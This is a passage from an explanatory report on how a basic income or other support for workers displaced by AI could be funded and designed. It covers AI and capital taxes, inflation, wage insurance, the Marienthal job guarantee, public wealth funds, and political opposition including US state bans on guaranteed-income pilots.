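| 31% tax on the extra capital income in the extreme scenario | About $3.24 trillion | About $12,000 |

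The amount in the last row is much larger than the others. Owners of capital receive $10.5 trillion more in the extreme scenario than in the modest one, and taxing the difference at 31 per cent would pay for the whole UBI. In the substantial scenario the difference is only $2.1 trillion, so even taxing all of it away would not cover the cost. AI could therefore fund a basic income only if it made the country far richer than it is now and the government could tax the owners of capital.

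The smaller taxes would provide much more per person if the money went only to workers who have to change occupation. McKinsey's forecast implies that there will be about 1.1 million of them a year in the United States. $9 billion would give each of them about $8,200, so a tax of a few per cent makes more sense for retraining than for a UBI.

### What exactly to tax

A fixed tax per token is easy to evade. As *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) warns, a provider decides how its system splits text into tokens, so it could halve its tax by making them twice as long. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of token taxes, avoids most of this problem by proposing a tax on the customer's bill. At a rate of 10 per cent, $1 of tokens would bring the government 10 cents however the provider counts them. Such a tax is nearly the same as a tax on revenue.

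Cornelißen's objection applies to revenue taxes too. In a few years almost every program will contain an AI model, and nobody will agree on how much of the price of an accounting package is AI revenue. The tax would also hit the European AI firms that Wildberger wants to encourage. Experts consulted for *Experten zerlegen Vorstoß zur KI-Steuer* (Kipper, 2026) warned that it would threaten medium-sized businesses and German competitiveness without addressing the cause of the welfare state's financial problems.

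Cornelißen would instead charge companies a levy on all the value they add, meaning wages plus profits. German social insurance contributions come to about 42 per cent of gross pay, shared between employer and employee, up to an earnings ceiling. Suppose two firms each add €10 million of value, but one pays €8 million in wages and the other €2 million. Ignoring the ceiling, contributions are €3.36 million at the first and €0.84 million at the second. A 21 per cent levy on value added would raise the same total, with each firm paying €2.1 million. Cornelißen would also charge a higher rate to firms with large profits and few staff.

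He would not exempt firms with few employees, because a law firm could then avoid the tax by automating and cutting its staff from 60 to 20. He also would not base the tax on recent job cuts, because a start-up that never hired anyone would pay nothing. The proposal avoids having to define AI, but it becomes a tax on nearly the whole economy rather than on AI. That breadth is also why it could raise a lot of money.

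Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, favour taxing what people buy. (Korinek has an unpaid position on Anthropic's economic advisory council, which had no say in the article.) They would tax a consumer's chatbot subscription but exempt AI that businesses use, because a tax on business use adds to costs at every stage of production. Under that rule, an insurer could automate all its claims processing without paying any AI tax. Most automation of routine knowledge work would go untaxed, so the revenue for a basic income would have to come from taxing general consumption.

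A consumption tax of about 15 per cent, on top of existing taxes, would fund the $12,000 payment. Owners of capital would find it hard to avoid for ever, since they would pay it when they spent their money. Unlike a tax on investment income, it would not penalise people for delaying their spending. But recipients of the payment would also pay the tax, and if shops passed it on in full, $12,000 would buy what about $10,400 buys now. Growiec and colleagues find that a consumption tax would reduce inequality less than a tax aimed at capital.

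### Gains, profits and borders

Gordon and Patel think that taxing capital income properly would do more than any special tax on AI. Much of the wealth from AI comes from rising share prices, and American law taxes those gains only when the owner sells. A founder whose shares rise by $1 billion owes no income tax on the gain unless he or she sells them. When the founder dies, the heirs can treat the shares as if they had bought them at that day's price, so no one ever pays income tax on that gain. Leddy reports that the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a left-leaning research group, wants to tax such gains as they build up or when they pass to heirs.

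Revenue from these taxes would swing with the stock market, while a UBI costs the same every month. The government would have to save in good years or borrow in bad ones. Some owners would also keep their shares longer if only sales were taxed.

Profits can move abroad more easily than people can. Suppose an AI company earns €100 million in Germany before paying a €90 million licence fee to its own subsidiary in a country that taxes profits at 15 per cent. If Germany taxes profits at 30 per cent, it collects €3 million instead of €30 million. Jean (2026), in *Universal Basic Income*, doubts that governments could stop this in time. More than 130 countries negotiated a minimum tax of 15 per cent on multinationals, but it has many exceptions and the rate is far too low to fund a UBI. Jirmann, who works for a German tax justice group, wants international rules against profit shifting and a tax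 on excess profits instead of an AI tax.

A tax based on where customers are is harder to avoid, because a German insurer can't easily hide its location. *Position* therefore proposes collecting token taxes in the country that uses the AI, which would also give poorer countries some of the revenue. But a company that downloads a free model and runs it on its own computers receives no bill for tokens. The entrepreneur Palmer Luckey objects that taxing domestic AI would make untaxed foreign models more attractive, and that enforcement would require surveillance.

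How much a tax on AI services slows adoption depends on the rate. Suppose an insurer can replace a $50,000 clerk with AI services that cost $30,000. With a 3 per cent tax on those services, the insurer still replaces the clerk and pays the government $900. The insurer would keep the clerk only if the rate were above 67 per cent, and then the tax would raise nothing from that job. Gordon and Patel likewise argue that any AI tax that slows automation much will not raise much money. A low rate would still discourage some uses where the saving is small, but those uses add least to output.

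### Whether prices would rise

A UBI's effect on prices depends on whether taxes or newly created money pay for it. Many people overlook this difference when they object that giving everyone $12,000 would raise prices until the money bought nothing extra.

In the four-person country, the government takes $48,000 in tax and pays out $48,000, so total income is unchanged. Spending would still rise somewhat, because people on low incomes spend more of each extra dollar. If the two poorest people spend 95 per cent of the $18,000 they gain, and the richest would have spent 60 per cent of it, spending rises by $6,300, or about 4 per cent of total income. That could push prices up while the economy adjusted, but not year after year, and the central bank could offset it by raising interest rates. Rents could still rise where homes are scarce, even if average prices held steady.

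New money is different because nobody has less to spend. Roughly,

price growth = growth in total spending − growth in output

Suppose spending normally grows by 4 per cent a year and output by 2 per cent, so prices rise by 2 per cent. Printing the whole $3.24 trillion would create new money equal to a tenth of GDP each year. If that raised spending growth to 14 per cent, prices would rise by about 12 per cent a year. With borrowing, inflation would fall between these two rates, because lenders give up some of their own spending or investment.

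The effect of large payments on prices seems to depend on whether businesses can meet the extra demand. Economists at the San Francisco Fed estimated in 2022 that American pandemic support, which was funded by government borrowing and included cheques to most households, may have added about 3 percentage points to inflation by the end of 2021. Supply chains were disrupted at the time, so people had more money to spend on fewer goods. In an earlier GiveDirectly trial in Kenya, one-off transfers worth about 15 per cent of the local economy raised prices by only about 0.1 per cent, apparently because local businesses had spare capacity.

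Musk replies that AI and robots will increase output faster than the government creates money, so prices will fall. In the example above, output would have to grow by 12 per cent a year to keep inflation at 2 per cent. Growth reaches 15 per cent by 2030 in Anthropic's extreme scenario, so Musk's argument is coherent in that scenario. If output grew by 12 per cent a year and spending by only 4 per cent, prices would fall by 8 per cent a year, and a central bank could reasonably create money and hand it out to stop the fall.

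Nothing like that has happened yet. A government that printed the payments now, in the expectation of later abundance, would get the inflation first.

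## Other ways to support people whose work is automated

A UBI is expensive mainly because it pays everyone. The alternatives either go to fewer people or start with much smaller payments. Unemployment insurance and wage insurance replace lost income. Job guarantees, public hiring and retraining help people get back into work. Public wealth funds give people a share in the ownership of companies.

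Two hypothetical Americans show how much the choice matters. One is a 50-year-old payroll clerk who earned $50,000 a year until the employer automated the work. The other is a 22-year-old accounting graduate who has spent a year applying for jobs without getting one.

### Unemployment insurance and wage insurance

The simplest change would be to make unemployment insurance pay more and last longer. Under the Texas formula, the clerk would receive $500 a week for up to 26 weeks, or at most $13,000. If the benefit were 60 per cent of former pay for a year, the clerk would receive $30,000, two and a half times a UBI of $12,000. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* proposes a national minimum benefit, wider eligibility, and payments that automatically last longer when layoffs surge. Bruenig (2026) argues in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state* that welfare states have already worked out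 how to support people without jobs, and that more productive technology makes this easier to afford.

Edwards (2026) thinks health insurance is the main obstacle to better long-term support in the United States. People who keep a former employer's cover must pay the employer's share of the premium as well as their own. A single person's plan costs roughly $9,000 a year, about three-quarters of a $12,000 UBI.

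Unemployment insurance also stops when the clerk takes a new job, even one that pays much less. Wage insurance covers part of that drop. If the new job pays $40,000, which is $10,000 less than the old one, a programme that makes up half the difference adds $5,000 a year for a limited time. Researchers have proposed such schemes since at least the late 1980s, according to *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021).

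The best evidence on wage insurance comes from an American programme for workers who lost jobs because of foreign trade. It paid up to half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, but only to people who were at least 50 when they started the new job. Younger workers could get only the programme's training and longer unemployment benefits. The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive studied the programme using records of 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms, and summarise their study in *Wage Insurance* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024). They compared people who lost their jobs shortly before and shortly after turning 50. The two groups are otherwise much alike, so a sudden difference at 50 is probably due to wage insurance.

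In the two years after losing their jobs, workers eligible for wage insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to be employed. The difference had disappeared after four years, but by then they had earned over $18,000 (26 per cent) more, not counting the insurance payments. Most of the gain came from returning to work sooner. Critics had feared that the payments would push people into poor jobs, but their new jobs were no worse than those of the younger group. Even under conservative assumptions, Hyman and Kovak found that the government recovered the full cost through taxes on the extra earnings and lower spending on unemployment benefits.

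Other public programmes might also treat people differently from the age of 50. To check for this, NBER's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* looked at workers on either side of 50 whose applications the government had turned down.

These results are unusually relevant to the payroll clerk, who is almost exactly the same age as the workers studied, but less relevant to a displaced worker of 30. The workers in the study had also spent longer in their jobs and had less education than the average displaced American. If every applicant were eligible for a wage top-up, employers might offer lower wages, so a national programme could help workers less than this small one did.

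A programme for people displaced by AI could also miss many of them if they had to prove that AI caused their job loss. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) concludes that the trade programme failed to reach many of the workers it was meant to help. Wage insurance for anyone who loses a job would avoid this problem but cost more.

Parsons (2023) points out in *How should job displacement wage losses be insured?* that many countries require severance pay instead. If the rule were two weeks' pay for each year of service, a clerk with 15 years at the firm would get about $29,000. The payment doesn't depend on the next job, so it gives nobody a reason to accept a lower wage. But a clerk who finds equally good work within a week gets as much as one whose pay never recovers.

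### Creating jobs instead of sending cheques

Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden on the economy, argues that governments should aim for full employment if AI destroys many jobs. Sperling (2026), in *On AI*, makes four objections to a UBI and to equal dividends from AI profits:

- They undervalue the purpose and social contact that people get from work.
- They neglect full employment, which raises wages and gives workers more power.
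- Their cost would leave too little money for creating jobs.
- They overlook useful work that needs doing, for example in care and education.

The evidence on unemployment and health supports much of the first objection, although a UBI would not stop anyone from working. As for the second, supporters of a UBI also say it would give workers more bargaining power. A UBI would help the clerk turn down a bad offer, but the clerk would get a better one only from an employer who needs staff. Irwin and Brown quote Sperling's view that "tighter job markets give workers options".

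The third objection depends on how much money there is. A 10 per cent tax on AI revenue might raise $30 billion a year. That would give each adult only $111 a year, but it would pay for 500,000 public jobs at $60,000 each, including overheads. If AI made the country rich enough to afford a large UBI, there might be enough money for public jobs too.

Sperling draws on the New Deal, the American response to the Great Depression. President Roosevelt chose to employ young men in conservation work through the Civilian Conservation Corps, although his aides told him that cheques could cost much less because the Corps had to house, feed and supervise its workers. Chan and colleagues cite research that found taking part lengthened the men's lives by about a year and raised their lifetime earnings by 4.6 per cent. The same research found similar results in a randomised trial of Job Corps, a modern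 version. Both programmes were for young people, so this evidence applies better to the graduate than to the clerk.

Sperling's plan is for a future with major job losses. With unemployment at 4 per cent, many of the people who took new public jobs would come from other employers. That could still be worthwhile if care homes and schools are short of staff, but total employment would rise by less than the number of new posts.

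### The job guarantee in Marienthal

A job guarantee is a public offer of paid work to anyone who wants it. From October 2020 to March 2024, Austria's employment service tested one in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal, where Jahoda had studied unemployment 90 years earlier. Residents who had been out of work for at least nine months got about eight weeks of preparation and then a job with a subsidised private employer or at a new social enterprise. They could refuse the job without losing their benefits, but nobody who was offered one refused.

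Kasy and Lehner helped design the trial, which they describe in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025). They matched 62 participants in pairs and randomly chose one person from each pair to start four months before the other. In February 2021 they compared those already in the programme with those still waiting.

| | Started early | Still waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of days in work since October 2020 | 53% | 6% |
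| Monthly income | €1,280 | €888 |
| Benefits of work, such as activity and recognition (0 to 1) | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Wellbeing (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Self-rated social status (0 to 1) | 0.59 | 0.60 |

The early group felt more active and more recognised by others, but their anxiety, depression and physical health did not clearly change. A year later, Kasy and Lehner compared participants with unemployed people in similar towns and found that most of the benefits remained, although only 30 per cent of the people in those towns answered the survey.

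The job guarantee in Gramatneusiedl does not seem to have made people stop looking for work while they waited for a guaranteed post, which is one worry about such schemes. People who had been unemployed for less than nine months found jobs faster than those in similar towns. Long-term unemployment in the area fell by about 1.5 percentage points, more than in any of 25 comparison towns. Total unemployment fell by about one percentage point, but nearly a third of those towns did at least as well, so that result could be chance.

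The programme cost more than its supporters had predicted. In 2023, INET Oxford forecast that it would cost about the same as paying unemployment benefits. Kasy and Lehner later found that total spending per person was 28 per cent higher than in similar towns, at €1,092 a month against €850. The government may have recovered most of that difference, since Kasy and Lehner estimate that taxes and social insurance contributions returned about 30 per cent of the programme's costs.

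The trial doesn't show that a job is better than cash, because participants also had about €390 a month more than those still waiting. A fair test would give a third group the same extra money without the job. Kasy and Lehner think the money is unlikely to explain such large effects. The American cash trial supports their view, since $1,000 a month brought no lasting improvement in mental health, but the German trial is evidence against it, since it found large gains in wellbeing.

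A guarantee like this would be a last resort for the payroll clerk. It would begin after nine months without work and pay the minimum wage for the occupation. That wage was around €1,500 a month in Gramatneusiedl in 2020, less than half the local average.

### Whether the new jobs would be drudgery

Jobs created for displaced workers could replace one kind of drudgery with another. A clerk who found payroll tedious may not like picking up litter any better, or working in a care home where nobody has time to talk to the residents. The work could also be pointless if officials invented it to keep people busy.

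The Austrian programme avoided much of this by fitting jobs to people. A 60-year-old with several degrees, who had sent more than 600 applications in three years, documented Marienthal's history with the local museum. Others worked as carpenters, tailors and gardeners. Because people could refuse, the organisers had a reason to offer work that somebody would want. But the enterprise employed only 45 people, and had instructors and social workers to support them. It would be hard to give each person the same attention in a programme for a million.

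Care and teaching involve plenty of useful work, but conditions are often poor. Brookings' *A people-first vision for the future of work in the age* describes overcrowded classrooms and excessive caseloads, and recommends minimum staffing levels, which would create jobs and improve existing ones. *When intelligence is abundant* gives the hypothetical example of kindergarten classes of six. Sixty children need three teachers in classes of 20 and ten in classes of six. Hiring more people could therefore make the work less exhausting, but schools would need money to pay the seven extra teachers, and not every payroll clerk whose job is automated would be suited to teaching.

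Public jobs can also be too attractive. Chan and colleagues report that government jobs in the Gulf states offered such good pay, security and light workloads that many young people stayed unemployed while they waited for one. A job guarantee has to pay enough to be worth taking without drawing people away from other useful work.

### Retraining

Retraining would suit the clerk if there were good jobs nearby that needed a skill the clerk could learn. Past retraining has had mixed results. Meyers and Besanko, in *Adjusting to Automation*, report that only 37 per cent of people trained through the American trade programme found work in the occupation they had trained for. Solon and Gramm, in *Government Won’t Help AI Job Transition*, conclude that earlier programmes did little for displaced workers and raised costs for everyone else.

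In randomised trials, some kinds of training have raised earnings much more than others. In a large American trial in 28 areas, people who were offered government-funded training earned no more over the next two and a half years than those offered only job-search help and advice. Sectoral training, which prepares people for particular jobs that local employers need to fill, raised earnings by 12 to 34 per cent in trials that the economist Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed in 2022. Those programmes chose their applicants carefully, and most participants had low wages to begin with, so a clerk who used to earn $50,000 might gain less.

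Solon and Gramm's criticism is therefore fair for general training, but not for the sectoral programmes or wage insurance. Age also affects whether a course is worthwhile. If a course costs $20,000, including lost pay, and raises earnings by $3,000 a year, the clerk earns an extra $45,000 by the age of 65 and the graduate an extra $129,000.

Even if retraining helps a clerk find work, it may not raise total employment, because the clerk may take a post that another applicant would have filled. Where AI has reduced the number of suitable jobs, training mainly changes who gets them. Kasy and Lehner cite a large French trial of job counselling in which some of the gains came at other job seekers' expense.

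### A public share in AI companies

A public wealth fund owns shares and other assets on behalf of citizens and can pay them the returns. Universal basic capital gives each person shares of their own. The difference matters most to people who are short of money, because they could sell their shares to pay the rent but would then receive nothing from later growth. A public fund keeps the shares for everyone but gives people less control over them.

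*Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Sam Altman backed public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", which would give each person a share of the computing power that runs AI. The graduate might use that share to start a business, while the clerk would probably sell it. The share's value would depend on how the government defined it. If everyone got a fixed amount of computing worth $1,000 and the price of computing halved every year, the share would be worth $125 after three years. A fixed percentage of all AI computing would hold its value better. *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?* (Girishankar, 2026) proposes giving communities, rather than individuals, access to computing, alongside training and help for new businesses.

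In 2026 Senator Sanders proposed a bill that would give the federal government 50 per cent ownership of AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, reports that Sanders wants the government to share the profits and to block company decisions that could harm Americans. That June, President Trump said he was discussing a "partnership" in which the public would receive "pieces" of the companies. Officials had already talked to Altman and other executives about firms voluntarily giving up shares, possibly to pay dividends to every household.

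David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, opposed public ownership. He warned that a government in control of AI could use it to censor, watch and manipulate citizens. He also blamed AI executives for making the idea popular by predicting huge job losses, and joked that he could almost support the bill as a "stupidity tax" on them.

Sacks's warning applies mainly to control. A fund could hold non-voting shares, and the public would still receive the dividends. Sanders would probably object, since he wants the power to stop harmful decisions. Even without votes, a government that earns more when AI companies do well has a reason to regulate them lightly.

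The payments would be small at first. If AI companies were worth $4 trillion, a fund that owned half of them would hold $2 trillion. If it paid out 4 per cent a year, it would distribute $80 billion, or about $296 per adult. A UBI of $12,000 a year would need a fund of $81 trillion, about two and a half times American GDP. The leading AI developers also make no profit yet, so the fund might have to sell shares to pay anything.

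A dividend varies by design because it is a share of what companies earn. Alaska's was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,312 in 2023. People can treat a payment like that as a bonus, but a basic income has to cover rent and food, which cost the same when profits fall. Recessions make the problem worse because they reduce profits just as more people lose their jobs.

One advantage of a dividend linked to AI profits is that it would rise when people need it, if AI displaces many workers and makes its owners rich. But competition could make AI so cheap that it displaces clerks without earning much profit, and then the dividend would be small.

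### The graduate who was never hired

The payroll clerk can use almost all of these policies. The graduate has no former wage to insure and no employer to pay severance.

| Policy | Payroll clerk, 50 | Graduate, 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance at 60% of pay for a year | Up to $30,000 | Nothing |
| Wage insurance | $5,000 a year for two years in a $40,000 job | Nothing |
| Severance pay | About $29,000 | Nothing |
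| Job guarantee on the Austrian model | A low-paid job after nine months | The same, if registered as unemployed |
| Sectoral training | A place, if accepted | A place, if accepted |
| Dividend from half of AI companies | About $296 a year | About $296 a year |
| UBI | $12,000 a year | $12,000 a year |

The programmes that pay the clerk most, including wage insurance and severance pay, all exclude people who haven't lost a job, as unemployment insurance does.

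A UBI would reach the graduate, but so would the payments Anthropic proposes for new workers who can't find a job. Either would provide an income but no experience. A job guarantee would provide experience, though perhaps not in accounting.

Governments could also pay employers to hire beginners, which would help the graduate start their career. But employers would also collect the subsidy for people they would have hired anyway. Suppose the government pays $10,000 for each of 100 junior hires, and employers would have made 90 of those hires without it. The ten extra jobs then cost $100,000 each. The same $1 million would give 83 graduates $1,000 a month for a year.

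## Who opposes a basic income and why

People oppose a UBI for reasons that often conflict. Many conservatives expect it to come on top of existing welfare programmes, while many defenders of the welfare state expect it to replace them. Trade unionists tend to want jobs and bargaining power instead of cheques. Some progressives like the idea but distrust the technology billionaires who promote it.

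### Welfare without work

In June 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that the left imagined a future in which people stopped working and lived on government benefits. He called this a fantasy and said it would not happen. His remark combines a forecast that AI will not end paid work with a judgement that a country living on welfare would be bad, and a person could accept either without the other.

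The Florida think tank Foundation for Government Accountability's *Why States Should Ban Universal Basic Income Schemes* makes the conservative case that unconditional cash discourages work, and that people who stop working become isolated and dependent on the state. It argues that the economy then has fewer workers to produce goods and pay taxes, and more people relying on those workers. Brad Zaun, a Republican state senator in Iowa, told NPR that neighbours, churches and non-profits used to help people who now depend on the government (*After a boom in cash aid to tackle poverty*, Michigan Public).

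The best evidence for this view is the OpenResearch trial, in which recipients worked about 5 per cent less and did not find better jobs. The foundation relies on weaker examples, namely the Seattle and Denver trials, in which payments shrank as families earned more, and the extra unemployment benefits of the pandemic, which people lost when they took a job.

A clerk who receives $900 a week in unemployment benefits would lose $100 a week by taking a job that pays $800. A clerk with a UBI of about $230 a week would keep it after taking the job and gain the whole $800, less tax. The foundation objects to welfare that leaves people better off at home than in a job, and by that standard a UBI improves on many existing benefits.

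A conservative can still reply that some people would settle for $230 a week, that more would do so once their friends had, and that short trials could not detect this. The reciprocity objection would remain even if nobody worked less.

### Cash in place of services

Defenders of the welfare state worry about what a UBI would displace. In 2019 Public Services International, a global federation of public sector unions, published a report by Anna Coote and Edanur Yazici that argued for spending the money on better public services instead.

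The argument for funding public services instead of a basic income is strongest where people's needs differ widely. Suppose five people in a group of 100 need care that costs £40,000 a year each. A public service can look after all five for £200,000. Divided equally, the same money would give everyone £2,000 and leave each of the five £38,000 short. Private insurance could fill the gap for some of them, but insurers charge more to people who are likely to need care, or turn them away.

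Some supporters of a UBI want it to replace the welfare state. The American political scientist Charles Murray proposed in 2006 that the government abolish its welfare and pension programmes and give every adult $10,000 a year. Most campaigners reject this. Members of the Basic Income Earth Network voted in 2016 to oppose replacing services or benefits if that would leave disadvantaged people worse off. The Foundation for Government Accountability, by contrast, criticises a UBI bill introduced in Congress in 2021 for cutting no existing programmes.

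The fear is therefore about one kind of UBI, but a government could start with another kind and gradually move towards it. Nicholson writes in *Sorry Elon, universal basic income won’t solve the AI jobs apocalypse* that paying every adult in Britain about £400 a month would cost over £200 billion a year, as much as the entire National Health Service. Even if supporters promise to protect services, they can't bind future parliaments, so a later government that was short of money might cut social care and tell people to pay for it from their UBI.

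### Jobs and bargaining power

Reiner Hoffmann, then head of the German trade union federation DGB, dismissed a UBI in 2018 as a *Stillhalteprämie*, a payment to keep people quiet. The underlying argument is about workers' power to strike. When an insurer's 500 claims staff strike, claims pile up and the insurer loses money every day. Once AI has replaced them, they could still vote and protest if the government froze their UBI, but they would have no work to withhold.

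The economist Ioana Marinescu, who thinks a UBI could be a practical response to AI, has a similar worry. She told Rogelberg (2026), in *Musk’s fantasy for a future where work is optional*, that people who grow rich from AI may later ask why they should pay for everyone else's problems.

Not all unions oppose a UBI. Andy Stern, a former president of the Service Employees International Union, one of America's largest, supports it partly because it could serve as a permanent strike fund. Britain's Trades Union Congress passed a motion in favour of the idea in 2016. A strike fund would help people who have jobs, since strikers with $1,000 a month can hold out longer, but it would not help people whose work nobody needs. As suitable jobs disappear, the reciprocity objection gets weaker and the unions' objection gets stronger.

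### Distrust of the sponsors

Elon Musk has called for a "universal high income" paid by federal cheques. For *Progressives skeptical of tech billionaires' UBI support* (2026), Semafor asked several Democrats in Congress about such support from tech billionaires. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez doubted that the billionaires would accept the taxes needed to pay for a basic income, "which would have to target AI". Bonnie Watson Coleman, who had introduced a bill for a UBI pilot, thought their motive was business, not charity. Neither objected to a basic income itself.

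Some opponents worry that companies can automate jobs now, while the compensation depends on a law that a future Congress may never pass. By the time Congress considers one, the owners of AI may be richer and better able to lobby against it. The New Republic's *The Left-Wing Policy That AI Evangelists Suddenly Love* makes this argument about Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. One of its founders had said the resulting wealth could fund a UBI for people who lost their jobs. But only governments can enact a UBI, and the magazine saw little sign that Washington would.

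Representative Ilhan Omar, who has sponsored a UBI pilot bill, told Semafor that the billionaires' support was welcome. A policy does not become worse because someone with selfish motives supports it. Ocasio-Cortez's doubt is also easy to test by asking a company whether it endorses a particular tax at a particular rate. Michael Tubbs, who ran the Stockton pilot as mayor, wants the people whom AI harms to own part of it rather than wait for a later payment.

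The industry is not united behind a UBI. According to Nicholson, Sam Altman said in April that he no longer believed in it as much, and Gina Raimondo, who leads the retraining initiative RAISE US, likened it to "the end of America".

No single design would satisfy all these critics. Adding a work requirement would please many conservatives, but the payment would no longer be a UBI. Keeping every existing service would reassure defenders of the welfare state, but it would require the higher taxes that conservatives dislike.

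### American states that ban local programmes

In the United States, opposition has led some states to ban guaranteed income pilots, starting with Arkansas in 2023. Five states had bans by spring 2026, according to the Local Solutions Support Center, which opposes such laws (*2026 Mid-Session Trends in State Preemption*, 2026).

| State | What happened |
|---|---|
| Arkansas | Ban enacted in 2023 |
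| Idaho, Iowa, South Dakota | Bans enacted in 2024 |
| Kansas | Ban became law in 2025 without the governor's signature |
| Arizona | Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed a ban in April 2024 |
| Wisconsin | Governor Tony Evers vetoed two bans, the second in December 2025 |
| Texas | Four bills failed in 2025 |
| Illinois, North Carolina | Bills pending in spring 2026 |

The center also listed an active bill in Wisconsin, despite the December veto.

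Most of the bans stop cities and counties, but not the state itself, from running programmes. The Idaho Legislature's *Preemption of Guaranteed Income Programs* (2024) covers regular, unconditional cash that people may spend on anything, but exempts programmes that require recipients to work, look for work or attend training. The Kansas Legislature's *House Bill No. 2101* (2025) applies to local programmes that use tax revenue, unless the legislature approves them. According to Axios' *Iowa Legislature bans funding for "guaranteed income" programs*, Iowa's law bars local governments from paying into programmes without work requirements. None of these laws would prevent Congress from creating a national UBI.

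The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2010* (2025) would have gone much further. It defined a guaranteed income programme as direct or indirect financial help to an individual, including gift cards and one-off payments. Read literally, that could cover a city's emergency help with rent after a flood. The bill passed the state Senate but died in the House, according to KERA News' *Bills banning guaranteed income programs fail at Texas legislature* (2025). Its text restricted only local governments and public funds. Campaigners at the Economic Security Project overstated its reach in *Community Organizations Buck Big Money Lobbyists’ Attempt to Ban Guaranteed Income* (2025), which says it would also have banned payments by non-profits and payments made with private money.

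Texas officials stopped one programme in court. Harris County, which includes Houston, planned to pay $500 a month to 1,900 people chosen at random from more than 82,000 applicants. In 2024 the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, sued, arguing that the payments would violate the Texas constitution's ban on gifts of public money. The county argued that reducing poverty is a public purpose, but the Texas Supreme Court temporarily blocked the programme the day before the first payments were due.

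Route Fifty's *States take aim at local basic income programs* (2024) reports that Paxton also objected to the random selection. About one applicant in 43 would have been paid, which can look arbitrary to the rest. But random selection also lets researchers compare recipients with similar people who got nothing. A programme that chose the neediest applicants might seem fairer, but researchers would learn less from it.

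The governors who decided on these bills mostly did not address whether cash discourages work. The Wisconsin Office of the Governor (2025) said Evers issued his second veto because he objected to the legislature's restrictions on local governments. The bill had passed 53 to 42 in the Assembly and 18 to 15 in the Senate, well short of the two-thirds needed to override him (Wisconsin Legislature, *Assembly Bill 165*, 2025). In Kansas, Laura Kelly, also a Democrat, made the opposite decision. She said she supported local control but feared that a guaranteed income would raise property taxes, which she considered already too high (Kelly, *Messages from the Governor*, 2025).

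Kansas had no guaranteed income programme to stop. Health leaders in Douglas County had included the idea of payments to low-income single mothers in a five-year plan, but the county commissioners never formally considered it, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Bill stopping cities, counties from using money to create guaranteed income programs*.

### Who lobbied for the bans

Supporters of cash aid blame the Foundation for Government Accountability for the spread of state bans on basic income. Harish Patel of the Economic Security Project told NPR that the foundation's lobbying arm hires lobbyists in many states and supplies "copycat bills". The news site Capital & Main also describes the foundation as leading the push for bans. The foundation did not provide anyone for NPR to interview, but it openly urges states to pass them.

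The bills' wording is consistent with a shared template. The UNC School of Government's *Local Govts/Guaranteed Income Programs* summarises North Carolina's bill, which has nearly the same definition as Idaho's law and the same three exemptions, for seeking work, working and training. The failed Texas bill had a similar list. The similarity doesn't show who wrote the template, since legislators often copy laws from other states.

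In Iowa, Americans for Prosperity also registered in support of the ban, while more than 20 groups registered against it. NFIB's *Governor Evers Hurts Wisconsin Small Businesses with Veto Pen* (2025) links the small-business lobby's support for the Wisconsin ban to high taxes and a shortage of workers. Employers who struggle to fill jobs have a reason to dislike a payment that lets people turn jobs down, though supporters of a UBI hope it will do exactly that.

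The foundation justifies the bans partly by the cost of the pilots. It estimates that they have spent more than $2.35 billion, including private money. Corinth and Mayhew's total for 122 pilots was $481 million, about a fifth as much, so the higher figure may include programmes that others would not call pilots. The foundation's claim that many organisers see pilots as a step towards a national programme is better supported. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *States Should Protect Guaranteed Income Initiatives and Other Unrestricted Cash Programs* replies that banning trials prevents states from learning what works. If cash does discourage work, as the foundation believes, larger trials would help to show it.

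Other states, by contrast, have funded or considered guaranteed income programmes. California has given grants to local pilots, according to Bogle's *Preemption and Guaranteed Income*. *Guaranteed Income Policies Proposed at the State Level* (2026), by Legislators for Guaranteed Income, counts more than 20 bills in 11 states that would create statewide programmes. None had become law at the time.

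### Three public votes

Voters have rejected a basic income, or a step towards one, in all three of the best-known votes on it.

| Vote | Proposal | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, June 2016 | Put an unconditional basic income into the constitution | 23.1% | 76.9% |
| Oregon, November 2024 | Tax large companies' sales and share the money among all residents | 22.5% | 77.5% |
| Hamburg, October 2025 | Test a basic income on 2,000 residents for three years | 37.4% | 62.6% |

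The Swiss proposal did not specify an amount, but campaigners suggested 2,500 francs a month for adults and 625 for children. They argued that people should be free to choose what they do, and that machines would take over more and more paid work. The government put the gross cost at 208 billion francs a year. It expected to recover most of that from wages and existing benefits, but about 25 billion would have required new taxes or cuts. It also warned that many low-paid people would no longer be better off working.

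Oregon's Measure 118 proposed paying residents from a 3 per cent tax on companies' sales in the state above $25 million. State analysts expected each resident to receive about $1,600 a year. Supporters said that large corporations paid too little tax. Opponents, including the Democratic governor, Tina Kotek, as well as Republicans and business groups, said the measure would raise prices and create a shortfall in the state budget.

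The argument about prices was serious because the tax applied to sales, not profits. A supermarket chain with $1 billion in Oregon sales would have owed $29.25 million. At a 2 per cent profit margin, it would have made only $20 million before the tax, so it would have had to raise prices or leave the state. Voters were therefore partly rejecting a badly designed tax.

Hamburg's voters had the least to lose, but they rejected a basic income trial that would have cost the city up to about €50 million and committed nobody to a permanent scheme. Supporters wanted evidence, while opponents thought the trial was a poor use of public money. Voters approved a stricter climate target for the city on the same day, so they were not simply rejecting every proposal.

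Voters in these three places were not asked what they would want if AI had already taken many jobs. The votes do show that support for a UBI is hardest to win when voters see a specific bill and its cost. Support was highest for the smallest commitment, but three votes in different places are too few to establish a pattern.

### How the question changes the answer

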